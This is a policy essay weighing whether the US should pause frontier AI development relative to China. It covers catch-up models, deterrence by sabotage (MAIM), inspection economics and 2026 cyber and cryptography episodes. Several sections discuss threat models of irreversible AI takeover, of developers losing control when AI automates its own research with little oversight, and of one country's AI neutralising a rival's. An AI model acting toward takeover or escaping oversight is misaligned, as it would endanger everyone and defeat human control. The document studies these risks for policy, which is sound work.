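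Suppose Moonshot reviewed 141,006 similar runs of a model about as capable as those Claude models. Finding three break-ins would give little reason to think an American company is more likely to keep control of its AI, while finding thirty would give good reason to think so.

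## Whether a lead brings lasting power or deterrence

An American lead could matter even if American companies are no better than Chinese ones at controlling AI. If both have a fair chance of keeping control, the first to succeed gains whatever power the AI provides. The value of the lead then depends on whether six months is long enough to gain lasting power.

The most ambitious answer is that the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to mean technological and other advantages great enough to achieve "complete world domination". Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that people who favor a race tend to treat several separate claims as one. Some possible AI system may give a superpower such an advantage even if the US could not build it soon. Advocates of a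 race also have to show that American dominance would be good and that the attempt would be worthwhile given China's reaction.

A country can be much stronger than an opponent and still fail to control it. The US was far stronger than its enemies in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and Mateusz counts all three wars as failures. A more extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have violently resisted every attempt at contact. Outsiders haven't taken control of the island partly because they have little to gain there and don't want a massacre, but the US would presumably want to avoid a massacre in China too.

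China also has nuclear weapons, which the US would have to neutralize to dominate it. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) notes that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked, so hackers can't easily disable them. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that superhuman AI engineers might invent much better missile defenses and weapons nobody has thought of. That may be right, but the US would still have to build the defenses and install them across a continent, which is hard to imagine in six months.

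### How AI research could widen a small lead

The best argument that six months could be enough is that AI may take over the work of improving AI. Hendrycks and Khoja call this an intelligence recursion, by which they mean fully autonomous AI research, as opposed to today's research by people with AI assistance. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI progress into a year. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is an AI entrepreneur.)

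Suppose the leader is six months ahead, AI normally gains 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, and research becomes ten times faster on the day a company fully automates it. The leader automates first and gains 70 points over the next six months. Then the follower automates too, and both advance at the same speed. The lead is still six months, but it has grown from seven points to 70. At the old rate, gaining 70 points would take five years, which is longer than the time from ChatGPT's release to the end of 2026.

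Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the United States and China are too close for either to dominate, noting that China has stayed about six months behind while AI has advanced at a manageable pace. A commenter on their essay gave a good reply, which was that a state's security depends on the gap in capability, and a small gap in time can become a large gap in capability if development accelerates.

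Amodei has made a stronger claim, that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". In the example, the advantage lasts only while fast progress continues. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would continue, because technologies usually show diminishing returns and because hardware, factories and electricity would become bottlenecks. Suppose progress stops 50 points above the level at which automation began. The leader reaches that ceiling in a little over four months. It is far ahead for part of a year, but its lead ends when the follower reaches the same ceiling six months after it did.

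Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. Amodei wrote in September that AI had begun to speed up its own development, yet the measured lead in October was still about six months. As the example shows, both can be true because faster research increases how much progress each month of the lead represents before it changes the number of months. The lead could also lengthen. If extra compute lets American companies do research 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, as Parrack estimates, the follower falls further behind even after it automates its research, though it would catch up at once if it stole the leader's model.

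Like Katzke and Futerman, Hendrycks and Khoja worry that developers could lose control during such a fast jump, because AI systems would be designing their successors with very little human oversight.

### Why most leads don't last

The law professors Arbel and Tokson object to calling the competition a race. The space race ended when someone planted a flag on the Moon, but nothing similar would end a competition in military AI, where both sides keep accumulating capabilities. This is a fair criticism of politicians who talk about "winning", though Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line and still wants to be ahead. Full automation of AI research would be the nearest thing to a finish line, if it gave the first company to reach it a large and lasting gain in speed.

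Arbel and Tokson's better argument is that knowledge about AI spreads quickly. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and said little about how it worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. OpenAI's competitors didn't need the details, because once o1 had shown that the approach worked, they could redirect their researchers to it. Competitors also copy more directly through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic has documented distillation campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax that involved more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson conclude that the faster America develops advanced AI, the sooner China will have it too.

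Arbel and Tokson also discuss the best counterexamples, stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the most advanced chips. Leads in both have lasted for decades because they rest on factories, huge investments and skills that engineers can't easily write down. They think AI is different, since its advances spread through papers, online access to models and researchers who change jobs. Models do spread this way, but AI companies train them on chips that only extreme ultraviolet lithography can make well. The American advantage in compute is therefore likely to last longer than the advantage in models. A company can also slow the spread by using its best model only for its own research, which gives competitors nothing to distill and no public proof that a new method works.

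Skeptics often cite the atomic bomb. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. The technology analyst Dan Wang makes a similar comparison in a passage quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* He expects Chinese companies to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence, so the advantage would have to be "decisive immediately" to be decisive at all.

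Sam Roggeveen argues in the Lowy Institute article that it mattered enormously who had the bomb in 1945, because the Second World War would have turned out differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built it first. He is less sure that coming second mattered much in the Cold War. The US nuclear monopoly did not stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948. On this comparison, a short lead is worth a great deal to a country already fighting for its survival and much less to one competing for influence. The US and China are now closer to the second position.

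AI helps researchers improve AI, whereas atomic bombs did not help physicists invent better bombs. A short monopoly on AI could therefore produce a larger advantage than a short monopoly on the bomb did. But the American monopoly on the bomb lasted eight times as long as the current AI lead.

Graylin's remaining argument is that power comes more from using AI widely than from having the best model. China accounts for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations and adds more electricity capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. A six-month lead means little to the US military, which can take more than 12 months to certify a model for secret work. Graylin cites reports that it planned its recent operations in Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was 20 months old.

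Delays of this length may not last, because a government could waive its certification rules in an emergency and very capable AI might help armies and companies adopt it faster. But while the delays last, they reduce what a country loses by pausing. If American forces typically use models that are 20 months old, halting frontier training for six months would hardly change what they use in the following year.

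### What the leader would have to do with its lead

The LessWrong essay *Contain and verify*, by someone who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, argues that the US would not be safe even if it built powerful AI before China and kept control of it, which is the case most favorable to the relative-lead view. If China later built an AI that could disrupt American nuclear command and control even occasionally, that would be a serious danger, and it wouldn't help much that the American AI could disrupt Chinese command and control more reliably.

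The author concludes that, besides arriving first, the US would have to prevent China from ever reaching certain capabilities and be able to verify that China had stopped trying. Otherwise China might eventually overtake the US, or lose control of its own AI while rushing to catch up. Getting China to yield might take "a truly dominant lead", which the US can't count on even if it stays ahead.

According to Arbel and Tokson, stopping China without its consent would require the US to conquer it, to destroy its ability to do AI research and keep watch forever, or to threaten it with annihilation. They call a preemptive attack on a peaceful competitor "a moral abomination" and think it could well lead to nuclear war. If the US won't do any of this, it has to persuade China to accept limits for its lead to protect it permanently.

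The US nuclear monopoly is also a discouraging precedent. In 1946 the US proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union refused and tested a bomb three years later. The US could not get the Soviets to agree even though everyone had seen the bomb work and the American lead turned out to be four years long.

*Contain and verify* is a little more hopeful because each country would like the other never to build certain systems. A commenter could not think of a reason for China to yield, and the author suggested that countries might instead develop powerful AI only through an international collaboration. The author also wants far more work on ways to confirm that a country is not building such AI. Diplomats and engineers can do that work whether or not the US is six months ahead.

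If the US gives up its lead in a pause, it therefore loses an opportunity to stop or bind China, not a protection it already has. That opportunity matters a lot to someone who thinks the US would use it well, and very little to someone who thinks the US would neither attack China nor get its agreement.

### When a lead invites attack

Katzke and Futerman warned that a rival might sabotage or attack the leader's project before it succeeds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to consider this, and propose a system of deterrence based on that expectation, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Because no state can rely on a rival's promise not to use superintelligence against it, a state that seeks sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. A state that does expect this may decide not to try.

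MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes the proposed steps, which escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centers, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy targets now because data centers are too large and too hot to hide underground, security at most companies is lax, and the chip supply chain is fragile.

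Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because they don't think states would keep to one without a threat of force. But their theory implies that a country doesn't have to be ahead to stop its rival, which supports the case for a pause. If the US had paused and China hadn't, American hackers could still attack Chinese data centers. If sabotage works, falling behind is less dangerous than the relative-lead view assumes, and pulling far ahead is more dangerous.

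Wildeford and Delaney doubt that threats to sabotage AI projects would work as a deterrent. They list seven features that make nuclear deterrence stable, among them that everyone can recognize a nuclear attack, see it coming and tell who launched it. They think sabotage of AI projects clearly lacks four of the seven and may lack the rest. The lack of a clear line is especially awkward because a company that automates a little more of its research every month never does anything that justifies an attack as obviously as a missile launch does.

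Hendrycks and Khoja answer that some of these features matter only for retaliation. A state that sabotages a project isn't responding to an attack, so it doesn't need to know who attacked or to have weapons that survive a first strike. They are right, and those features can be dropped from the list. They also argue that a vague line can still deter, since no rival has shut down the American power grid even though the United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response. They propose full automation of AI research as the line. But by late 2026 companies were already approaching it gradually, and an outsider would struggle to tell when one had crossed it.

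A rival would also have to notice in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this is harder than MAIM's inventors acknowledge. Spies can count data centers much more easily than they can judge the software running in them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it would need the inspections to detect.

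Even successful sabotage might only delay AI development. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm designed to destroy centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises about superintelligence, teams playing the US and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also predicts that deterrence would slow AI down without halting it permanently.

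Hendrycks and Khoja think a delay would still be worth having. On the absolute-capability view they are right, since slowing both countries is much of what a pause is for. But a government that expects only a delay has less reason to give up, and the methods most likely to stop it altogether are the most dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the US said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if companies protected their projects well against hackers and spies, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be very unstable.

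MIRI would set the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Rivals could see both and would have more time to react. But the threat would then cover most of a country's AI industry. If China were the holdout, the US would be threatening one of the largest industries of a nuclear power for doing what American companies had done until the pause.

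Rivals would plausibly consider sabotage, but this is much less likely to keep the peace. Some researchers at RAND propose instead to reduce the fear that leads to sabotage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that an all-out race is dangerous largely because states expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It recommends that the US become resilient enough to withstand a rival's success. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds mutual restraint and assurances. A country that can survive coming second has less reason to race or attack, and can pause at lower risk.

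### How a slowdown looks from China

Some Chinese experts see American talk of slowing down as part of the competition with China. Qi (2026) interviewed several of them in September for *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper. They saw little difference between Amodei, who wanted to slow down, and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who said the US could not have a moratorium without losing its competitive edge to China. They thought both men wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance.

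Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert, said that when staying ahead becomes harder, "you want everyone else to slow down". He predicted that no American company would actually slow down itself. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the warnings about runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

Global Times chooses its experts, so the article is better evidence of the message Beijing wanted to send than of what Chinese leaders believe. The foreign ministry was milder, warning against fear-mongering and "vicious competition" and calling for open and inclusive development. The experts are partly right, since Amodei does want to slow China down so that the US can pace itself. But his proposals for outside evaluators and speed limits at American companies are much harder to explain as a plot against China.

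A pause that used up the American lead would be hard to call containment, but one combined with stricter chip controls would fit the description well, even if American officials adopted the controls only to protect themselves during the pause.

### Two leads that American companies used for defense

Two episodes in 2026 are better evidence about short leads than analogies with the atomic bomb. In both, American companies found dangerous capabilities in their own models and used the time before others caught up to strengthen defenses.

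In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners instead of releasing it publicly, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Firefox's developers were among those who used the time well. Graylin considers the advantage "highly temporary", citing benchmarks on which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking, and reports that unauthorized people had gained access to Mythos. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public that same month.

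The lead over China was longer. Kimi K3 was still well behind the newest frontier models at hacking when government testers assessed it in July, so defenders had at least three months before a Chinese company had a comparable model, but only weeks before another American company did. The American competitor may have mattered more to criminals looking for a tool, although its public models had safeguards.

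Months later, many defenders were still not ready. In late August, more than 100 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, warned of a "limited window" to strengthen defenses, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They said hospitals, water treatment plants and other organizations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI. Five days later, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would at first have access to the model's strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

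The other case concerns encryption. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers had used Mythos Preview to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and a new attack on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use, unlike the discoveries that became public in December.

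On December 2, the US National Security Agency urged a faster move to stronger encryption because AI companies had told it about newly discovered weaknesses. The next day, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed a new and valid discovery about algorithms "currently in use". The British agency had learned of the discovery from the US through classified channels.

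In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government. They said the weaknesses did not immediately threaten the public or affect the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. They did not disclose their methods or name the algorithms.

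Both companies had planned to switch their own systems to the newer standards several years from now, but they now plan to do it in the first half of 2027. They have not said when they found the weaknesses, but it was before December. If a Chinese company's models are six months behind the ones that found the weaknesses, they could find them too by about the end of May, roughly when Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish the switch. Most banks, hospitals and governments will probably take longer than two of the world's richest technology companies.

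A rival might also need less than six months, because everyone learned from the warning that there was something to find. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the government's problem as how to warn the public without causing panic or helping adversaries. OpenAI had a similar problem with o1, when the release alone was enough to lead competitors to the right approach.

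This is the best evidence so far that being first matters. Because the weaknesses had always existed, an American pause would only have made it more likely that a holdout found them first. The holdout might have kept quiet and used them to read other countries' messages. As the joint statement put it, "American labs are not the only research labs." Under a global pause, however, nobody would have been training the models most likely to make the discovery.

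In both cases, the lead gave defenders a head start but gave the US no power over China. Anyone can use the results. Chinese users of Firefox get the same fixes as American ones, and Chinese banks can adopt the new encryption standards because they are public. The results also outlast the lead, since a fixed bug stays fixed when China catches up. A pause that began after most organizations had changed their encryption would therefore carry less risk from these weaknesses than one that began in December 2026.

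## How fast a holdout catches up when the leader stops

A leader that pauses alone stays ahead only until the holdout reaches the capability level at which the leader stopped. If China keeps its present pace, it closes a six-month lead in six months. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) explains why catching up might take twice as long and how a pause would then affect the risk of catastrophe.

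Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, took the main inputs from a scenario, so they are judgments, not measurements. Lifland and colleagues thought in August that the US was four to eight months ahead and that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. They also assumed, as an example, that AI developers working at full speed would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover along the way.

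Gan calls those 18 months the takeoff period, and the main pauses in the paper begin at its start. Lifland and colleagues' median estimates for that start date range from 2027 to 2030, so the results don't directly apply to a pause that starts today.

### Why a six-month lead can take twelve months to close

In the simplest version of the model, the holdout gains a + dG each month, where a is the gain from its own research, G is the remaining gap, and d is the share of that gap it closes each month through diffusion. Its own research adds the same amount every month, but diffusion adds less as the gap shrinks because there is less left to copy.

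Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks by a + dG each month. If it was G₀ at the halt, then after t months it is

G = (G₀ + a/d)e^(−dt) − a/d.

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T = ln(1 + u)/d, where u = dG₀/a.

The number u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. If the holdout was keeping pace until then, it was gaining a + dG₀ a month, so the raw lead was G₀/(a + dG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead gives

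(1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u.

With no diffusion, the holdout's catch-up time equals the raw lead, a ratio of 1. If diffusion and the holdout's own research contribute equally, the ratio is about 1.4. If diffusion contributes about four times as much as own research, the ratio is 2, so a six-month lead takes twelve months to close.

Take again the invented scores of 160 for the leader and 153 for the holdout, with both gaining 14 points a year until the halt. With a ratio of 2, the holdout's progress looks like this:

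| Months after the halt | Gap left (points) | Monthly gain from diffusion | Monthly gain from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

The holdout closes almost five of the seven points in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

Gan solved the formula for the amount of diffusion the scenario implies. If the holdout takes 12 months to catch up, diffusion has to supply 80 percent of its progress when the raw lead is six months, 94 percent when it is four, and 58 percent when it is eight. In the full model, where compute keeps growing and better AI speeds up research, the figure for a six-month lead is 81 percent.

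### Slowing down without stopping

A holdout can't overtake a leader that slows down but still advances at least as fast as the holdout could through its own research, because diffusion alone can bring the holdout level with the leader but not past it. If the leader advances more slowly than the holdout's own research allows, the holdout eventually overtakes it, unless the leader reaches the end of the takeoff period first.

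In the seven-point example, the holdout's own research adds 0.24 points a month, while the leader at full speed adds 1.17. The leader could cut its speed by almost 80 percent and still stay ahead. But that would take away most of the time it could later stop before the holdout caught up. At half speed, the gap settles at about 2.6 points, which the holdout could close in seven months instead of twelve.

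This is much more favorable to pacing than the assumption that China advances at the same rate whatever the US does, and the full model is more favorable still. In that model, the leader normally spends half its compute on capability research, but it could cut that share to about 0.86 percent and stay ahead. At 0.5 percent, the holdout overtakes it after about 20 months. Just above 0.86 percent, the lead is close to zero, so the leader would have almost no time to react if the holdout sped up.

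### Why the time to respond shrinks in a mutual pause

If both countries pause, the capability gap stays the same, but Gan assumes that they keep building data centers and that compute doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A secret project that starts later in the pause has more compute, so it takes less time to reach the frozen frontier.

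| Months into the pause when the holdout starts cheating | Months it needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

The leader has to detect the project and restart its own research within that time. If inspectors need ten months to find a hidden project, that is quick enough at the start of the pause. But if the project starts a year into the pause, the holdout passes the frozen frontier before the inspectors find anything. A long pause therefore needs inspections that get faster, or an earlier restart date.

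Gan also asks whether governments would pay for enough inspection. In the paper's example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a race is worth 1.0, and secretly advancing is worth 3.2 if the rival doesn't respond in time. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, both countries go back to racing. A country that cheats risks losing 1.5 to gain 0.7, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32 percent.

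Keeping the chance that high costs more as the time to respond shrinks. After 18.9 months, the inspections cost more than the pause is worth to either country. The agreement could last 31.8 months if inspections were half as expensive, but it could never start if they were twice as expensive. If the leader needed two months to restart its research, the limit would fall from 18.9 months to 10.9.

A 32 percent chance of getting caught may be enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but a government that cheats anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10 percent would take six times as much inspection, far more than either country would pay for in the example. A government that thinks one successful breakout would be a disaster should consider this level of deterrence much too weak.

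Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal, includes a five-year pause, far longer than any of these limits. But Gan takes compute growth as given, while under Plan A the two governments would control the supply of new chips. If they stopped adding compute, the time to respond would stay at 12 months throughout the pause. Capping new data centers may therefore help a long agreement as much as better inspections would.

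### The danger of holding AI and the danger of advancing it

A pause doesn't remove all the danger, because the most capable systems stay in use. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper about a leader without a rival, separates two sources of risk. State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability, and it builds up every month people keep running it. Step hazard is the danger of training a more capable system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far developers advance, not how fast.

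A pause stops step hazard, but state hazard continues. A slowdown leaves total step hazard unchanged, because developers still take every step, and adds months of state hazard. It therefore helps only if people learn something in the extra time. In the scenario, if safety research achieved nothing, delaying the leader by a year by limiting capability research would raise the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points.

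A 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period lowers the risk by almost five points, even if safety research does nothing to reduce it. The leader waits while its systems are still fairly safe, then uses its accumulated compute to get through the dangerous capability levels faster. The same pause raises the risk if it begins after about month 13.

That result is fragile because it assumes that a sudden jump in capability is no more dangerous than a gradual rise of the same size. A hurried restart gives developers less time to notice that something has gone wrong. Lifland and colleagues warn that compute left unused during an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed.

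Most of the benefit of a pause comes from safety research. Gan assumes that a month of it at the usual level of effort removes 8.3 percent of all later risk. Gan derives that number from another judgment by Lifland and colleagues, that good regulation could reduce the 75 percent risk to about 40 percent while the US stayed ahead of China. Gan treats the regulation as equivalent to a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to achieve the same reduction. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and Gan calls this the paper's central unknown.

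### What a pause does to the risk

With a holdout added, the model gives the chance of catastrophe from either country's AI. In each pause below, safety research continues.

| What the two countries do | If the first to finish ends the danger from both | If both continue until they finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | No figure |
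| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

In the middle column, pausing alone for a year is almost as good as pausing together. The leader spends the year on safety research while its systems are at their least dangerous, then restarts with four times as much compute, pulls away from the holdout again and finishes first. The holdout's systems account for only ten of the 29 percentage points. The main advantage of a mutual pause is that it can last longer, since a leader that pauses alone loses its lead after 12 months.

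The risks in the right-hand column are much higher because of a single assumption. In the middle column, the danger from both countries ends as soon as either one finishes the takeoff period. Gan suggests this could happen "through a defensive intervention", in which the winner's AI stops the other side's from doing harm. In the right-hand column, the slower country's AI remains dangerous until that country finishes too. This raises the risk after a two-year mutual pause from 7 percent to 79 percent.

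The relative-lead and absolute-capability views disagree largely about whether the first country to build very powerful AI can protect everyone from the second country's AI. The order of arrival matters a great deal if it can, but otherwise being first protects nobody for long.

The numbers don't match the two sides' usual conclusions, though. A 12-month unilateral pause cuts the risk from 80 percent to 29 under the assumption that makes a lead valuable, but only from 99 percent to 94 under the assumption that fits the absolute-capability view.

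Supporters of the relative-lead view could reply that the table counts only catastrophes, so a world in which China finished first and dominated everyone else would count as a success. Supporters of a long halt could reply that most of the 79 percent comes from both countries resuming after two years and racing to the finish, which they don't want.

Gan acknowledges that the first-arrival rule is an assumption. It holds only if the winner can control its own AI and is able and willing to neutralize its rival's. Arbel and Tokson's doubts about stopping China without its consent apply here too, unless purely defensive AI turns out to be good enough. The winner may be able to block some dangers from its rival's AI but not others, which would put the truth somewhere between the two columns. The figures of 29, 27 and 7 percent are best cases until someone shows how the winner would neutralize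 its rival's AI.

### Overtaken, but first to finish

In one of Gan's runs, the leader pauses for 36 months while the holdout keeps going. The holdout passes the leader after a year and stays ahead for the next two, but the leader finishes first, in month 39.6.

Once the holdout passes the leader, it has nobody to copy and must rely on its own research, which is about 13 percent as fast as the leader's would be at the same capability and date. Meanwhile, the leader's compute has doubled six times, so when the leader restarts, it gets through the whole takeoff period in under four months instead of 18.

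The run shows that the leader can lose its lead without losing the race. A supporter of the relative-lead view might find this alarming, since two years in front could give the holdout enough time to use AI for hacking or coercion. Someone who cares only about who finishes first would have much less reason to fear a pause.

It also requires American companies to expand their compute 64-fold during three years in which they aren't allowed to train a better model. Leicht's worry that a pause would scare off the investors who pay for data centers applies strongly here. Without that compute, the four-month comeback wouldn't happen. A comeback that fast might also be the most dangerous part of the scenario.

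### When careful rules at home raise the risk abroad

Some rules that make the leader's own AI safer increase the total risk when the holdout is racing. Gan tests two that Lifland and colleagues proposed, the cap on monthly risk and the rule that companies may use only older models for AI research. If the calculation leaves out the holdout, the cap lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 65, and the older-model rule lowers it to 68. When the holdout is racing, the cap raises the total risk from 80 percent to 97, and the older-model rule raises it to 87.

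Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff period. That gives the holdout time to get close when AI is most dangerous, so the world has two very risky programs instead of one. The holdout's contribution to the risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47 under the cap and to 36 under the older-model rule. Fixing the leader's compute shares works much better because it spreads the delay over the whole period. If the leader spends 5 percent of its compute on capability research and 25 percent on safety, the total risk falls to 41 percent.

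Lifland and colleagues instead want to slow down late, when stronger AI could help with safety research and a month is worth more. Gan's main scenario leaves out that benefit because it assumes a month of safety research is equally productive at the beginning and the end. Under that assumption, a risk cap in the companion paper, which has no holdout, lowers the chance of catastrophe by about ten percentage points. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period, the cap lowers it by 65 points. The case against slowing late could therefore look very different if AI turns out to be good at safety research.

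The harmful effect also depends on the first-arrival assumption. If both countries continue until they finish, the risk is 99 percent with or without the cap, and the older-model rule lowers it to 97 percent. Still, the warning that a government shouldn't judge a domestic rule by its domestic effects alone is sensible.

### How much of China's progress is copying?

The 12-month catch-up time depends on the claim that diffusion supplies about 80 percent of the holdout's progress. Gan derived that share from the 12-month figure, so it can't be evidence for the figure. Lifland and colleagues based their estimate on China's reliance on American models and algorithms, but they didn't measure it.

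In Gan's main scenario, the holdout's own research is as fast as the leader's would be with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. Judging roughly by compute, that looks very low for China. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) repeats the nine-to-one estimate of the American compute advantage, which would give China 11 percent as much compute as the United States.

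If a leading American company does research 1.9 times as fast with equally capable AI, as Parrack also estimated, its Chinese rival's own research is about 53 percent as fast, four times the speed Gan assumes. Diffusion would then need to supply only about a quarter of China's progress to keep the lead at six months. Using this estimate in Gan's equations changes three of the main results:

| | Gan's scenario | With Parrack's research speeds |
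|---|---|---|
| Time to close a six-month lead | 12 months | About 7 months |
| Share of compute the leader must spend on capability research to stay ahead | 0.86% | About 14% |
| First to finish if the leader pauses for 36 months | Leader, in month 39.6 | Holdout, in about month 28 |

In the last case, the holdout finishes eight months before the leader is due to restart.

Chinese companies may get less out of their compute than American ones, which would put Gan's scenario closer to the truth. Z.AI's missed launch in November also fits the view that distillation matters a lot. But the argument for the 80 percent figure is weak, and any estimate from seven to twelve months for China to close a six-month lead is reasonable.

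The holdout could also change its behavior during the pause. In an older scenario, the AI Futures Project expected China to gather its scattered compute into one national project. If a holdout six months behind had as much research compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months even without diffusion. The catch-up model assumes that the holdout absorbs about a tenth of the gap each month, and it also leaves out the theft of a complete AI model.

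Policies against copying help, but only moderately. If the US halved the rate of diffusion, catch-up time in Gan's scenario would rise from 12 months to about 15. Cutting the speed of the holdout's own research by a quarter, for instance through stricter chip controls, would raise it to 13.5 months. The 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic hopes for assumes American companies keep developing AI, so it doesn't measure how long they could safely stop.

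### Safety research and what governments want

Gan assumes that the holdout learns about safety half as fast as the leader normally does. Under that assumption, a 12-month American pause leaves a 94 percent risk if both countries continue until they finish. The risk falls to 62 percent if Chinese safety research is as productive as American research, and to 47 percent if Chinese companies keep their slower program but also adopt half of what American researchers learn.

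Little evidence supports the assumption that China learns half as fast. But the assumption shows why a leader that pauses should publish its safety research, since a discovery kept secret protects people from only one country's AI.

How much the leader learns during a pause is just as uncertain. In the companion paper's version without a holdout, a 12-month pause with safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe by 55 percentage points. If the research is only a quarter as productive, the reduction is 21 points. Lifland's view that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown is hard to reconcile with a model in which one year removes most of the risk.

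Gan finds that a longer takeoff period also raises the risk that remains under the best unilateral pause. That risk is 29 percent if takeoff lasts 18 months and 49 percent if it lasts 36, even when the first to finish ends the danger. In the 36-month case, the best pause would start almost 15 months into takeoff, when the systems that stay in use are more capable.

Gan acknowledges that the values behind the inspection results are invented. They give each country half the power after a race, although a US with far more compute would probably expect more. If the leader expected 60 percent, the agreement could last only 2.9 months instead of 18.9, because the holdout would lose less by returning to a race in which it expected a smaller share.

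The inspection example also uses different risks from the rest of the paper, 10 percent under cooperation and 40 percent in a race. When Gan substitutes the model's own 2.3 and 80 percent, a leader that catches China cheating early in the pause prefers to keep waiting, because restarting the race would probably end in disaster. China would know that, so the threat to restart wouldn't deter it. The threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement works from about month six to month ten. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the threat is believable from the start, but avoiding a race is worth so much less that within days the countries are no longer willing to pay for inspections.

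A negotiator therefore shouldn't treat 18.9 months as a forecast. It is much safer to conclude that the time to respond shrinks during a pause, provided compute keeps growing. In every variation where a cheating country needs some time to gain a decisive advantage, its rival has less time to respond after two years of pausing than it had at the start.

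## What a catch-up estimate means on each view

An estimate that China would catch up 12 months after an American halt is an estimate of when the US would lose its lead, which is what matters on the relative-lead view. Supporters of the absolute-capability view care about when anyone would build a dangerous system. They can't infer that from the estimate, because in month 12 China would only have reached the frozen American frontier, and the danger threshold may be well above it.

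tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, would ask instead, "What would the US-China gap look like if we slowed down?" That is a better question for anyone planning a pause, but it is still about the gap. The date of a dangerous Chinese system also depends on how fast China could go with nobody to follow.

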